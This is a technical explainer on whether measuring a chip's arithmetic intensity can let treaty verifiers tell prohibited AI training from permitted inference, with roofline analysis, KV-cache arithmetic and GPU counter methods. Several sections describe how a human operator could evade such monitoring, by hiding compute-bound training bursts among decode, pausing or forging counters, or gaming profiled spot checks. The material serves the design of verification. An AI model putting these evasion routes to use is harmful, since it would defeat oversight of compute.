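# Arithmetic intensity as a way to tell AI training from inference

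## Training, inference and the two limits of an AI chip

Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations a computation performs for each byte of data it moves to or from memory. Engineers use it to find out whether a chip's arithmetic speed or its memory bandwidth will limit a program. Training a language model usually takes a great deal of arithmetic per byte, while generating text with a finished model usually takes very little. Someone checking compliance with AI rules might therefore be able to tell which kind of work a chip was doing by measuring its arithmetic and memory traffic, without seeing the model, the data or the code.

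That would matter for any agreement that restricts making new models but lets people keep using old ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty of this kind. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning additions or multiplications) and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Further training of models that predate the agreement would have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. Running those models to answer questions (inference) would stay legal.

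The same chips can be used for both training and inference. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same rate, a thousand of them would need about twelve days. A data centre of that size could serve a chatbot for most of the year and use the chips for a prohibited training run for two weeks, so knowing where the chips are isn't enough. Scher and colleagues write that monitoring "starts with discerning" whether chips are running existing AIs or training new ones. Their draft requires the operator to switch the chips off if the monitoring body cannot get enough assurance.

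Other proposals run into the same problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include some way to check what chips are doing, such as resident inspectors or sensors on the hardware. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026), the verification plan in *AI 2040* begins with an inference-only stage, in which monitored chips may only run permitted models, and allows verified training later. In each case, a verifier checks whether the other parties are keeping to the rules, and an operator runs the monitored chips and may have reasons to mislead the verifier.

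### What a chip computes in training and in inference

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes a transformer as a stack of identical layers. Each layer has an attention block, which lets each token use information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and accounts for roughly two-thirds of the weights and the arithmetic. Both parts mostly multiply the numbers that represent tokens by large matrices of weights. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token.

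Training repeats one cycle, the training step, many times. Each step begins with a forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of existing text through the model and the model predicts the next token at every position. Because the text already exists, the model can make all these predictions in parallel. The software then compares the predictions with the real tokens and computes a single error value. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers and calculates a gradient for each weight, meaning how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The backward pass takes about twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). Finally, an optimizer update moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and the next step begins with the new weights.

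Training also requires storage that a finished model doesn't need. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations, and the optimizer keeps running statistics on every weight. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, gives figures for Llama 2-13B, which has 13 billion weights. Training it might take 40 GB for the weights, 100 GB for the optimizer's statistics and around 2.5 TB for activations, spread over many chips. For inference, one copy of the weights at two bytes each takes 26 GB, and the activations take negligible space.

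In inference the weights stay fixed, and the difficulty is that the output does not exist yet. The model has to produce one token, append it to the text, and run again to produce the next. Done naively, this would mean reprocessing the whole text for every new token. In practice the software saves two sets of numbers for each token as it goes, the keys and values that later tokens use in attention, and this store is the KV cache. With it, inference falls into two phases:

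- Prefill processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel and fills the KV cache.
- Decode generates the output, normally one token per sequence per pass. Every pass rereads the weights and the cache and adds one more token's keys and values to it.

How To Scale Your Model puts the cache for Llama 2-13B at 6.7 GB for a single sequence of 8,192 tokens, so four sequences of that length take up more memory than the model. Newer designs store much less per token, but the cache still grows with every token and every additional user.

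Of the quantities that matter here, batch size is the easiest for an operator to vary. It is the number of sequences the chips process together in one pass. Batching saves memory traffic because the weights, once fetched, can serve every token in the pass. The number of tokens for a given batch size depends on the phase. With a batch of eight sequences of 4,096 tokens each, a training or prefill pass processes 32,768 tokens, while a decode pass processes only eight because each sequence contributes just its newest token. This gap causes most of the difference in arithmetic intensity between training and decode.

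An operator can narrow the gap by decoding for more users at once, but a larger batch tends to make each user's tokens arrive more slowly. This delay matters in inference because somebody is usually waiting, whereas in training only total tokens processed per second matter. Each extra sequence also has its own KV cache, which takes up memory and has to be read on every pass.

### Compute units, memory and the roofline

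An accelerator is a chip built to do the matrix arithmetic of AI models, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The two parts that matter here are a large set of compute units, with a small amount of fast memory close by, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the main memory, which holds the weights and the KV cache. Data travels from HBM to the compute units, which do the arithmetic and send the results back.

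*Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) lists the H100 as having 80 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, and 132 groups of compute units with 256 KB of fast shared memory each. The shared memory totals about 34 MB. The weights of Llama 2-13B take up 26 GB, more than 700 times as much, so the chip has to stream them from HBM on each pass.

Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOPs a chip performs divided by the number of bytes it moves between HBM and the compute units. It varies widely between operations. When a chip adds two long lists of 16-bit numbers, it reads four bytes, does one addition and writes two bytes for each pair, so the intensity is one-sixth of a FLOP per byte, however long the lists are. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 2n³ FLOPs and moves 6n² bytes if the chip reads each matrix once and writes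 the result once. The intensity is then n/3, or about 1,365 FLOPs per byte when n is 4,096. At this size, the chip uses each input number thousands of times, so the time spent fetching it hardly matters.

Whether a given intensity counts as high depends on the chip. Any operation needs at least two amounts of time:

arithmetic time = FLOPs ÷ peak FLOP/s

memory time = bytes ÷ memory bandwidth

A well-written program fetches the next data while it works on the current data, so the two times overlap and the longer one sets the pace. Dividing the FLOPs by the longer time gives the roofline rule, which Patel and Singh use to compare accelerators:

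attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

The roofline model is named for the shape of its graph, which plots speed against arithmetic intensity. The limit on speed rises with intensity where memory bandwidth is the constraint, then turns flat at the chip's peak FLOP/s. The corner is the ridge point, and its intensity equals peak FLOP/s divided by memory bandwidth. Work to the left of it is memory-bound, and faster arithmetic would not help because the compute units are already waiting for data. Work to the right is compute-bound, so faster memory would not help.

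For the H100, Zadouri and colleagues divide a peak of 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic by 3.35 TB/s and get a ridge point of about 295 FLOP per byte. In other words, the chip could do 295 operations in the time it takes one byte to arrive. Work that offers fewer leaves some of the arithmetic idle, in these proportions:

| Arithmetic intensity (FLOP per byte) | Attainable speed on an H100 (TFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
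|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 33.5 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 335 | 34% |
| 295 | 989 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 100% |

Real programs fall somewhat short of these upper limits, partly because fetching and computing never overlap perfectly, and the corner where the limits meet is more rounded in practice than on paper. The ridge point also differs from chip to chip. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates 240 FLOP per byte for Google's TPU v5e, so a job at 270 would be compute-bound there but memory-bound on an H100. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), which presents a simulator of GPU inference, makes the same point about different generations of GPU. A verifier therefore can't use one cut-off for every chip.

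The roofline also helps explain a provision in the treaty draft of Scher and colleagues, which would let the monitoring body restrict a chip's FLOP/s or its memory bandwidth "in order to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training". Suppose it capped an H100 at a tenth of its peak arithmetic, about 99 TFLOP/s. A job with an intensity of 10 could still reach 33.5 TFLOP/s, as before, but a job above the original ridge point would run ten times slower. If inference runs far below that ridge point and training runs above it, the cap would slow training and leave inference unaffected. Otherwise the cap would fail, and so would any attempt to tell the two apart by measuring their arithmetic intensity.

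### The four premises

What these agreements forbid is not itself a matter of memory traffic. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, whether by gradients or by some other method of search or learning, and they explicitly include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Nothing in that definition requires a particular number of FLOPs per byte. To get from a measured intensity to a conclusion about training, a verifier has to rely on four premises:

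1. Decode is memory-bound.
2. Training is compute-bound.
3. Inference is mostly decode.
4. An operator cannot cheaply change any of this.

The usual argument for the premises about decode and training is that a decode pass processes few tokens, so it gets little use out of each weight it fetches, while a training pass processes many and gets much more. If both premises hold, a verifier can tell a chip that only decodes from one that only trains. But real inference also includes prefill, which Patel and Singh class as compute-bound, on the same side of the ridge point as training. The method therefore also needs the premise that inference is mostly decode. That premise depends more on how people use models than on how models work, and it could hold for one data centre but not another.

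The premise about cost is probably the hardest to satisfy, because under an international agreement the operator may be a government that wants to cheat. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud customer who disguises training as something else, and controls only its own software, from an operator who owns the hardware. The operator controls everything that runs on it, including scheduling, and could also falsify the readings unless something in the chip prevents it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider evasion by well-resourced states. They expect that it would be difficult to classify such an opponent's chip activity from non-invasive measures such as power consumption, but think it might still be feasible, especially if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could collect correctly labelled examples.

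The pattern could also fade without anyone cheating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) states that workload classification can currently tell training from inference, but only while their computational signatures remain distinct. It warns that the two may become harder to separate as they converge.

Some of these premises would cause false alarms if they were wrong, and others would cause missed training runs. If decode is compute-bound in some data centre, or if prefill takes up most of the work there, inference will look like training. The verifier will then get false alarms and may have chips switched off even though the operator broke no rule. If training can run at low intensity with drawbacks the operator will accept, it will look like ordinary inference and the verifier will miss it. For an agreement meant to prevent a dangerous model from being trained, a missed run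 is much worse than a false alarm. False alarms still matter, because an operator whose inference often triggers them can more easily explain away an alarm caused by training.

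## What the ratio depends on and how it can be measured

The premises about decode and training are claims about what limits a chip, and no instrument reports that directly. A verifier has to work it out from other readings, which is easy to get wrong because people often run three ideas together:

- Arithmetic intensity is a property of a computation as somebody has programmed it. How long the work takes doesn't enter into it.
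- Being memory-bound or compute-bound is a relation between a computation and a particular chip's ridge point.
- Utilization is what a meter reads, namely the share of a chip's peak arithmetic or peak memory bandwidth in use over some period.

### From utilization to intensity

A simple identity connects the three. Over any period,

compute utilization = FLOPs ÷ (time × peak FLOP/s)

bandwidth utilization = bytes ÷ (time × memory bandwidth)

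If we divide one by the other, the time cancels:

compute utilization ÷ bandwidth utilization = arithmetic intensity ÷ ridge point

Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, applies this to a model with 671 billion weights that decodes for 64 sequences at once on Nvidia's H20 chips. Liu calculates an intensity of about 11 FLOP per byte, which is 0.15 times the ridge point of 74. So when the memory runs at 80% of its peak, the compute units run at 12% of theirs. This low compute utilization results from running this job on this chip, not from a software fault.

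Because time cancels, a chip that sits idle for half of every minute has the same ratio as one that never stops. Idle time does lower compute utilization. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on a group of Nvidia's internal clusters averaged only about 20% compute utilization over two weeks. In one robotics job, someone had left a debugging setting on, and the chips spent most of each training step waiting for extra messages between machines. Removing the setting raised utilization 2.5 times. The setting had added waiting but hardly any matrix arithmetic, so the job's arithmetic intensity was probably much the same before and after. A verifier who took low compute utilization as a sign of inference would have mistaken this training job for inference.

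### The same job on different chips

The ridge point varies more than tenfold between chips. In the table below, the H20 and the 8-bit H100 figures follow Liu. The A100's arithmetic peaks come from *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), and its bandwidth comes from *Profiling*, NVIDIA's documentation for its data-centre monitoring software. In *SLIM*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2026) used the H100 variant with 64 GB of slower memory.

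| Chip | Peak at 16 bits (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Ridge point at 16 bits | Ridge point at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 4.00 | 37 | 74 |
| A100, 40 GB | 312 | 1.56 | 201 | 401 |
| H100, 80 GB | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 590 |
| H100, 64 GB | 989 | 1.62 | 610 | 1,220 |

A 16-bit job at 100 FLOP per byte is memory-bound on the 80 GB H100, where it uses the full memory bandwidth but only 34% of peak compute. The same job is compute-bound on the H20, reaching peak compute with 37% of the memory bandwidth. A job at 400 FLOP per byte would be memory-bound on one of the two versions of the H100 and compute-bound on the other, so an inventory that lists only "H100" doesn't give a verifier enough information.

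Even a single chip's ridge point changes, because peak arithmetic speed depends on the clock, and the chip slows its clock to control heat and power. During one long matrix multiplication on an H100, Pedersen and colleagues recorded a mean clock speed of 1,352 MHz, against a maximum of 1,830 MHz for this kind of arithmetic. If memory bandwidth stayed the same, the effective ridge point was about 218 at the mean speed, compared with 295 at the maximum.

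### What moves the ratio itself

Numerical precision affects both a job's arithmetic intensity and the chip's ridge point. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices has an intensity of 1,365 at 16 bits and 2,731 at 8 bits, since each number takes half the space. The H100's peak arithmetic rate and ridge point also double at 8 bits, so the job is no closer to being memory-bound. If the software instead stores weights in 8 bits and converts them to 16 bits for the arithmetic, the weights need half the memory traffic but the ridge point stays at 295, so intensity rises relative to the ridge point. Jobs that mix precisions in their arithmetic have no single ridge point. Pedersen and colleagues followed a training run on 6,144 GB200 chips that used 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, and had to calculate a weighted average of the three peaks.

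Kernel fusion can matter even more. A kernel is a program that the GPU runs as one unit, and separate kernels normally pass results to each other through HBM. Fusing them into one keeps the intermediate results on the chip. Attention is the important case, because it computes a score for every pair of tokens. Consider one attention head (one of several parallel copies of the calculation) with 4,096 tokens and 128 numbers per token:

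- The two matrix multiplications take about 8.6 billion FLOPs with or without fusion.
- The inputs and the output come to about 4 MB at 16 bits.
- The scores come to about 34 MB. Without fusion, the chip writes them to HBM, reads them back to normalize them, writes them again and reads them again, which adds 134 MB of traffic.

The intensity is about 62 FLOP per byte without fusion and about 2,050 with it, if the fused kernel reads each input from HBM once. Both versions compute the same result, but on an H100 the unfused version is memory-bound and the fused version is compute-bound. According to *KernelSight-LM*, the fused kernel FlashAttention is already widespread in production inference software.

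On-chip memory affects ordinary matrix multiplication too. The figure of 1,365 assumes that the chip reads each matrix from HBM once, but three matrices of that size total 100 MB and the H100's shared memory holds 34 MB. The software therefore works on small tiles, and a larger cache between the shared memory and HBM avoids many repeat reads from HBM. When that cache is too small, the chip rereads data from HBM and the intensity falls.

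The ratio therefore also depends on the level of memory at which bytes are counted. For a tile of 128 by 256 results, each step of the multiplication brings in 384 numbers, or 768 bytes, and performs 65,536 FLOPs. The intensity is about 85 when measured between the cache and the compute units, but may be above 1,000 at the boundary with HBM. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of small AI chips, lists several versions of the roofline for different levels of memory. Main memory is the usual choice for telling training from inference. *Estimating GPU Roofline Arithmetic Intensity with Off-the-Shelf LLMs and Compiler Artifacts* (2026) counts bytes at that level to sort 179 test cases on four GPU models into bandwidth-bound and compute-bound, using the ridge point for whichever precision dominates. An agreement that set a threshold would have to specify the memory level and how to choose the precision,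 or two honest inspectors could disagree about the same job.

The FLOP count depends on whether it includes padding. When a matrix doesn't divide evenly into tiles, the chip fills the gaps with zeros and multiplies those as well. Pedersen and colleagues found that this added 2–3% on average for large, well-aligned matrices but could exceed 50% for small ones. During decode, if the software used tiles 64 rows high for a batch of eight sequences, the chip would execute eight times the useful arithmetic. A verifier who calculated FLOPs from the model's design would then get an eighth of the intensity that the hardware counters gave.

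### Kernel profilers

The most direct way to measure arithmetic intensity is with a kernel profiler such as Nvidia's Nsight Compute, which counts the operations each kernel performs and the bytes it moves. The system for speeding up GPU programs presented in *Optimas* (2026) reads arithmetic intensity directly from Nsight Compute, along with more than 1,200 other counters.

Collecting this much detail slows the application considerably. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*, the profiler inserts its own libraries into the running application and intercepts its messages to the GPU driver. The hardware can only record a few counters at a time, so the profiler may run the same kernel repeatedly, saving and restoring the memory that the kernel changes. The counters themselves add very little delay; most of it comes from the repetition and from any extra instructions that the profiler adds to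 the kernel. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used Nsight Compute to check properties of models during inference. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead of that method at 1,200–5,300%, so an hour's work would take 13 to 54 hours.

Nobody could run a commercial data centre like that, so measurement would have to rely on spot checks. Recasens and colleagues worked in this way for their research, profiling runs with synthetic requests separately from their tests of live serving. But an inspector who asks for a profiled run measures whatever job the operator presents, and the operator knows when the profiler is on. The profiler also normally clears the GPU's caches between repetitions. Data that would be cached during normal operation must then come from HBM, so the measured intensity can be lower than the real one.

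### Always-on counters

For continuous monitoring, data-centre GPUs offer a much smaller set of readings with little or no overhead. Two of them are enough for the identity. Tensor activity is the fraction of clock cycles in which the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, are working. Memory activity is the fraction of cycles in which data moves to or from the chip's main memory; NVIDIA notes that about 80% is the practical maximum. Matrix multiplications make up 99.8% of the FLOPs in a typical transformer layer, according to Pedersen and colleagues, so ignoring the other arithmetic introduces almost no error.

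Pedersen and colleagues calculate compute utilization by multiplying tensor activity by the current clock speed as a share of its maximum. On an H100 with 15% tensor activity and a clock at 80% of maximum, that gives 12%. If memory activity is 80%, dividing compute utilization by it gives 0.15, which puts the job far below the ridge point. Tensor activity does not depend on the number format, so the verifier cannot tell whether the intensity is 44 FLOP per byte at 16 bits or about 89 at 8 bits. The verifier can still decide whether the job is memory-bound, because the ridge point shifts by the same factor.

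In controlled tests of single matrix multiplications, after Pedersen and colleagues corrected for padding, the method came within two percentage points of the true utilization at least 95% of the time. Across 608 real training jobs, the correlation between the counters and the utilization reported by the training software was only 0.53, partly because of errors in the software. One job on 288 GPUs reported 54% utilization when the counters gave 26%, because its formula overcounted the model's FLOPs about threefold. Leaving out 82 jobs with similar errors raised the correlation to 0.78. These errors were made by people trying to get the right number, which is a good reason for a verifier not to accept an operator's own FLOP count.

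Other common readings are less useful than they sound. "SM activity" counts a compute unit as active even when its work is stalled waiting for memory, so it can be high in both training and inference. Rahman and Tajdari used nine basic readings, including power, temperature and memory use, which they could collect every second without measurably slowing the work. None of these measures matrix arithmetic, so a classifier can use them, but the ratio cannot be calculated from them.

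### What averaging hides

All these counters report averages over an interval. Nvidia's monitoring software takes a reading every second by default and every 100 milliseconds at the fastest, but operators often keep far fewer. For *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (2026), Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues collected one reading a minute from 208 H100s for four weeks. Their counters add up activity continuously, so each reading includes short bursts but averages them with everything else in that minute.

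Suppose an H100 spends 15 seconds of a minute on prefill, using 60% of its compute and 10% of its memory bandwidth, and 45 seconds on decode, using 5% and 80%. The arithmetic intensity is about 1,770 FLOP per byte during prefill and 18 during decode. Over the whole minute, average utilization is 18.75% for compute and 62.5% for bandwidth, which corresponds to an intensity of 89. Neither phase ran at that intensity, but a steady job that did could produce the same averages. The combined figure is closer to decode's intensity because dividing total FLOPs by total bytes weights each phase by the bytes it moved, and decode moved 96% of them.

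The same thing would happen if the 15 seconds of prefill were training. An operator could hide short stretches of compute-bound training among long stretches of decode, and a verifier who takes one reading a minute would see only a moderately higher average. Readings every second would separate these stretches, but not individual passes. At full bandwidth, an H100 reads the 26 GB of weights in Llama 2-13B in under 8 milliseconds, so even a reading taken over 100 milliseconds can cover a dozen decode passes.

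### Power draw

Power is a poor substitute for the ratio, although it is easy to measure and roughly follows how hard a chip is working. Calculating the ratio requires separate figures for arithmetic and memory traffic, and a power meter gives only one reading. Arithmetic and memory traffic both use energy, so a memory-bound job and a partly idle compute-bound job can draw the same power.

Kimpson and colleagues point out that the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the data is stored and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. They tried to use power measurements to put a limit on how much computation an operator could hide, which is a different problem from identifying the type of work, and concluded that power measurements alone give only a weak limit.

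### Which readings depend on the operator's software

The main advantage of a power meter is that it can sit on the supply cable, outside the operator's software, whereas the readings that give the ratio depend on that software. According to *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (2026), Nvidia's profiler uses a closed-source library to choose what to count, and the GPU driver on the host machine writes those settings into the chip. The always-on counters need administrator rights, and one command pauses them for every GPU the monitoring program covers. Developers have to pause them before using some profilers, so an operator would have an innocent explanation for a gap in the record.

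*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) states that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that the H100 has no sealed log to prevent it. A cloud company runs the host itself, so this is mainly a problem for international agreements. Rahman and Tajdari assume hardware protection for that case. It would require tamper-resistant read-out and trusted firmware, which Kimpson and colleagues say do not exist yet.

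Monfared and colleagues tried a method that doesn't use the counters. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle, such as a large matrix multiplication with random inputs, and times the answer. If other work is competing for the chip, the answer tends to come late. This can reveal that the chip is busy, but not how many FLOPs per byte the other work performs.

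## Why generating one token at a time is memory-bound

For each new token in a decode pass, the chip mainly multiplies the token's numbers by the model's weights and, in attention, compares the token with all the earlier ones, whose keys and values are in the KV cache. Batching greatly raises the arithmetic intensity of the weight multiplications, because all the sequences in a batch use the same weights. It doesn't raise the intensity of attention, because each sequence has its own cache.

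### Multiplying by the weights

Meta's Llama 3 70B is a convenient example because its dimensions are public. It has about 70 billion weights and is dense, meaning that every token uses all of them. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its feed-forward networks expand the 8,192 numbers that represent a token to 28,672. The matrix for this step has about 235 million weights and takes up 470 MB at 16 bits per weight.

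When the chip decodes for one sequence, it multiplies each weight by one number and adds the result to a running total. That is two FLOPs per two-byte weight, or an intensity of 1 FLOP per byte. With 64 sequences, the chip fetches each weight once but uses it 64 times, so the intensity is about 64. In general, for M sequences and an N-by-K matrix, a 16-bit layer takes 2MNK FLOPs and reads 2NK bytes of weights, a ratio of M. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the weights account for most of the memory traffic in these multiplications.

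The exact value is slightly lower because the chip also reads the inputs and writes the results. How To Scale Your Model includes that traffic. For a batch of B and a D-by-F matrix,

intensity = 2BDF ÷ (2BD + 2DF + 2BF)

For the Llama matrix, this gives an arithmetic intensity of 63.4 at batch 64, and reaching the H100's ridge point takes 309 sequences rather than 295. The batch size is therefore a good enough estimate of the intensity.

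In decode, 309 sequences means 309 separate requests in progress at once. The corresponding number for Google's TPU v5e is 240, and How To Scale Your Model describes even that as difficult to reach outside bulk inference. The TPU's number falls to 120 if the chip stores the weights in 8 bits but calculates in 16.

### Reading the KV cache

Attention uses three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, the key and the value. To process a new token, the chip compares its query with the key of every token so far, which gives each earlier token a score. It then adds up the values in proportion to those scores. In Llama 3 70B each list has 128 numbers per attention head, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). For one head, each token in the cache then requires:

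- 256 FLOPs to multiply the query by the key
- 256 FLOPs to multiply the value by its score and add it to the total
- 512 bytes of reading, for a key and a value at 16 bits

The intensity is 512 ÷ 512, or 1. A longer context or a larger batch increases the arithmetic and the reading by the same factor, so the intensity stays at 1. Sixty-four sequences need 64 times the arithmetic, but the chip also has to read 64 different caches.

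This result is for ordinary multi-head attention, in which every query head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key-value head. Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so the chip uses each key and value it fetches for eight queries. It does the same arithmetic but reads an eighth as much data, which raises the intensity to 8. Zadouri and colleagues also count the memory traffic for the queries and outputs. For g query heads per key-value head and L cached tokens, they get gL ÷ (g + L), which is 7.99 for this model at 8,192 tokens.

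### A whole pass of a 70B model

Ribar, Chelombiev and colleagues (2024), in *SparQ Attention*, combine the two parts. Suppose a model has N weights, each sequence has C numbers in its KV cache, and g query heads share each key-value head. One sequence then needs N multiply-and-add operations for the weights and gC for attention. For a batch of B sequences, the chip performs B(N + gC) of these operations. It reads the weights once and every cache once, or N + BC numbers in total. Dividing the operations by the numbers read gives

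intensity = (N + gC) ÷ (N/B + C)

At 16 bits this is already in FLOPs per byte, because a multiply-and-add is two FLOPs and a number is two bytes. As the batch grows, N/B shrinks towards zero and the intensity approaches a ceiling:

maximum intensity = N/C + g

For Llama 3 70B, each token adds 2 × 80 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 numbers to the cache. That comes to 163,840 numbers, or 328 KB. A context of 8,192 tokens therefore has a C of 1.34 billion and takes up 2.7 GB, compared with 140 GB for the weights. With N at 70 billion and g at 8, the formula gives these values:

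| Batch size | Data read per pass (GB) | Share from the KV cache | Intensity (FLOP per byte) | Highest possible share of an H100's peak compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 143 | 2% | 1.1 | 0.4% |
| 8 | 161 | 13% | 8.0 | 2.7% |
| 64 | 312 | 55% | 33 | 11% |
| 256 | 827 | 83% | 50 | 17% |
| 1,024 | 2,889 | 95% | 57 | 19% |
| Unlimited | – | 100% | 60 | 20% |

At a batch size of 1, two H100s would need at least 21 milliseconds to read the data for one token, but could do the arithmetic in 0.08 milliseconds. Increasing the batch from 1 sequence to 64 raises the intensity about thirtyfold, but increasing it further to 1,024 less than doubles the intensity, because by then most of the memory traffic is KV cache. Weight traffic and KV cache traffic are equal at a batch size of about 52, where the intensity is half its ceiling.

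The intensity of 33 at batch 64 is an average of 64 for the weight multiplications and 8 for attention. Above roughly 300 sequences, the weight multiplications become compute-bound on an H100, while attention's intensity stays at 8. If the chips shared the work evenly at batch 512, they would spend about 15% of each pass on compute-bound weight multiplications and 85% reading caches. Always-on counters would show an average intensity of about 55.

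Memory capacity keeps most operators well short of the ceiling. A server with eight 80 GB H100s has room for the weights and at most 186 caches of this length, which limits the intensity to 47. Splitting the model over eight chips doesn't change the intensity, since each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic and an eighth of the reading. But Zadouri and colleagues point out that if an operator divides attention by heads across more chips than there are key-value heads, the chips have to store duplicates. With 16 chips, each would read a full key-value head for only four query heads. The intensity of attention would fall to 4, and the ceiling for the whole pass to about 30.

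### How the ceiling varies

The ceiling depends on the size of the model relative to one sequence's cache, so it falls as contexts get longer and generally rises with model size. The formula gives the following ceilings for the three Llama 3 models, each of which has 8 key-value heads of size 128:

| Tokens of context | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 64 | 217 | 782 |
| 8,192 | 19 | 60 | 208 |
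| 32,768 | 8 | 21 | 64 |
| 131,072 | 5 | 11 | 28 |

If the sequences in a batch have different lengths, the average length determines the result. Only the 405B model at 2,048 tokens has a ceiling above the H100's ridge point of 295. Short contexts, attention designs that store less per token, and speculative decoding can each raise the ceiling that far.

Other calculations show the same pattern. Ribar and colleagues find that the ceiling for Llama 2 70B, which also has eight query heads per key-value head, falls from 104 at 4,096 tokens to 32 at 16,384. For Llama 2 7B, which uses ordinary multi-head attention, the ceiling is only 7 at 4,096 tokens. *Wavefront Decoding* (Ha and Kim, 2026) derives ceilings for two small models that run the same layers several times for each token. Between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens, the ceiling falls from 13 to 2.5 for one model and from 38 to 5.6 for the other.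 The paper compares these figures with a ridge point of 292 for Nvidia's B200, a newer chip with a little over twice the H100's arithmetic throughput and memory bandwidth.

However, decode can be compute-bound on chips with low ridge points, such as the H20, without any unusual software. Llama 3 70B at 8,192 tokens passes the H20's ridge point of 37 FLOP per byte at a batch size of about 84.

### Decoding for one user

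The formula assumes that the chip reads every number once and that reading limits the speed. This can be tested by shrinking the weights while leaving the number of multiplications unchanged. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) reports such a comparison for Qwen-2.5-7B on an L4, a GPU with only 0.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Decoding one token for one sequence took 62.3 milliseconds with 16-bit weights. With 4-bit weights and software well suited to the chip, it took 17.4 milliseconds, which is 3.6 times as fast for roughly a quarter of the weight traffic. If arithmetic had been the limit, smaller weights would have made little difference. Two other 4-bit software packages took 45.2 and 59.4 milliseconds, so the saving also depends on how well the software handles the compressed weights.

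Chen found that even the memory was mostly idle on faster chips. The main experiment covered three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on four GPUs, with a batch size of one. For Qwen-2.5-7B at 2,048 tokens, the L4 achieved about 81% of its peak bandwidth and the H100 only 27%. Chen attributes the difference to the time the CPU takes to launch each kernel, which matters more when the GPU finishes its kernels quickly. Recording the whole series of launches and replaying it made the H100 1.26 times faster and the L4 only 1.03 times faster. That supports the explanation, but the speedup would still leave the H100 at about 34% of peak bandwidth, so launch delays can't be the only cause.

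Ha and Kim saw the same effect on an older workstation GPU. One of their two models ran at 18% of the speed that memory bandwidth would allow, and the GPU was idle 65% of the time. Replaying recorded launches made ordinary decoding of that model about 2.5 times faster.

A chip that decodes for a single user may therefore show low readings for both compute and memory. A verifier who expected decode to use nearly all the memory bandwidth would miss this decoding. The ratio of the two readings is a better guide because idle time doesn't affect it. Padding to 64-row tiles could raise the measured intensity to about 64 even at batch 1, still far below 295.

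### Decoding with large batches

As an operator adds sequences to a batch, throughput rises quickly and then levels off. Some researchers had attributed this plateau to decode becoming compute-bound at large batch sizes. Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025) tested that explanation in *Mind the Memory Gap* by profiling individual kernels on an H100 with 64 GB of memory. They ran OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B in the model-serving program vLLM. Each synthetic request had 161 input tokens and 338 output tokens, the averages in a collection of real chatbot conversations. They compared a batch of one with the largest batch that fitted in memory, which ranged from 80 sequences for the largest model to 512 for the smallest.

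The intensity of attention stayed between 0.5 and 1 FLOP per byte at both batch sizes, close to the theoretical value of 1 for multi-head attention. For OPT-1.3B with one of the two attention programs tested, the published traffic and speed figures imply an intensity of 0.61 at batch size 1 and 0.64 at batch size 512. The intensity of the weight multiplications rose with batch size, as theory predicts. At the largest batch sizes, attention used 93–96% of the chip's memory bandwidth, and its kernels spent more than half their cycles waiting for data.

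This explains the plateau in throughput, which for OPT-2.7B rose only 34-fold, from 225 tokens per second at batch 1 to 7,607 at batch 256. In OPT-1.3B, attention grew from about 5% of decode time to more than 40%, while weight multiplications fell from around 50% to under 10%. Idle time also contributed to the plateau. At batch 512, the GPU sat idle for up to 30% of the time while the host processor prepared the next pass, so average bandwidth was lower over all of decode than during attention.

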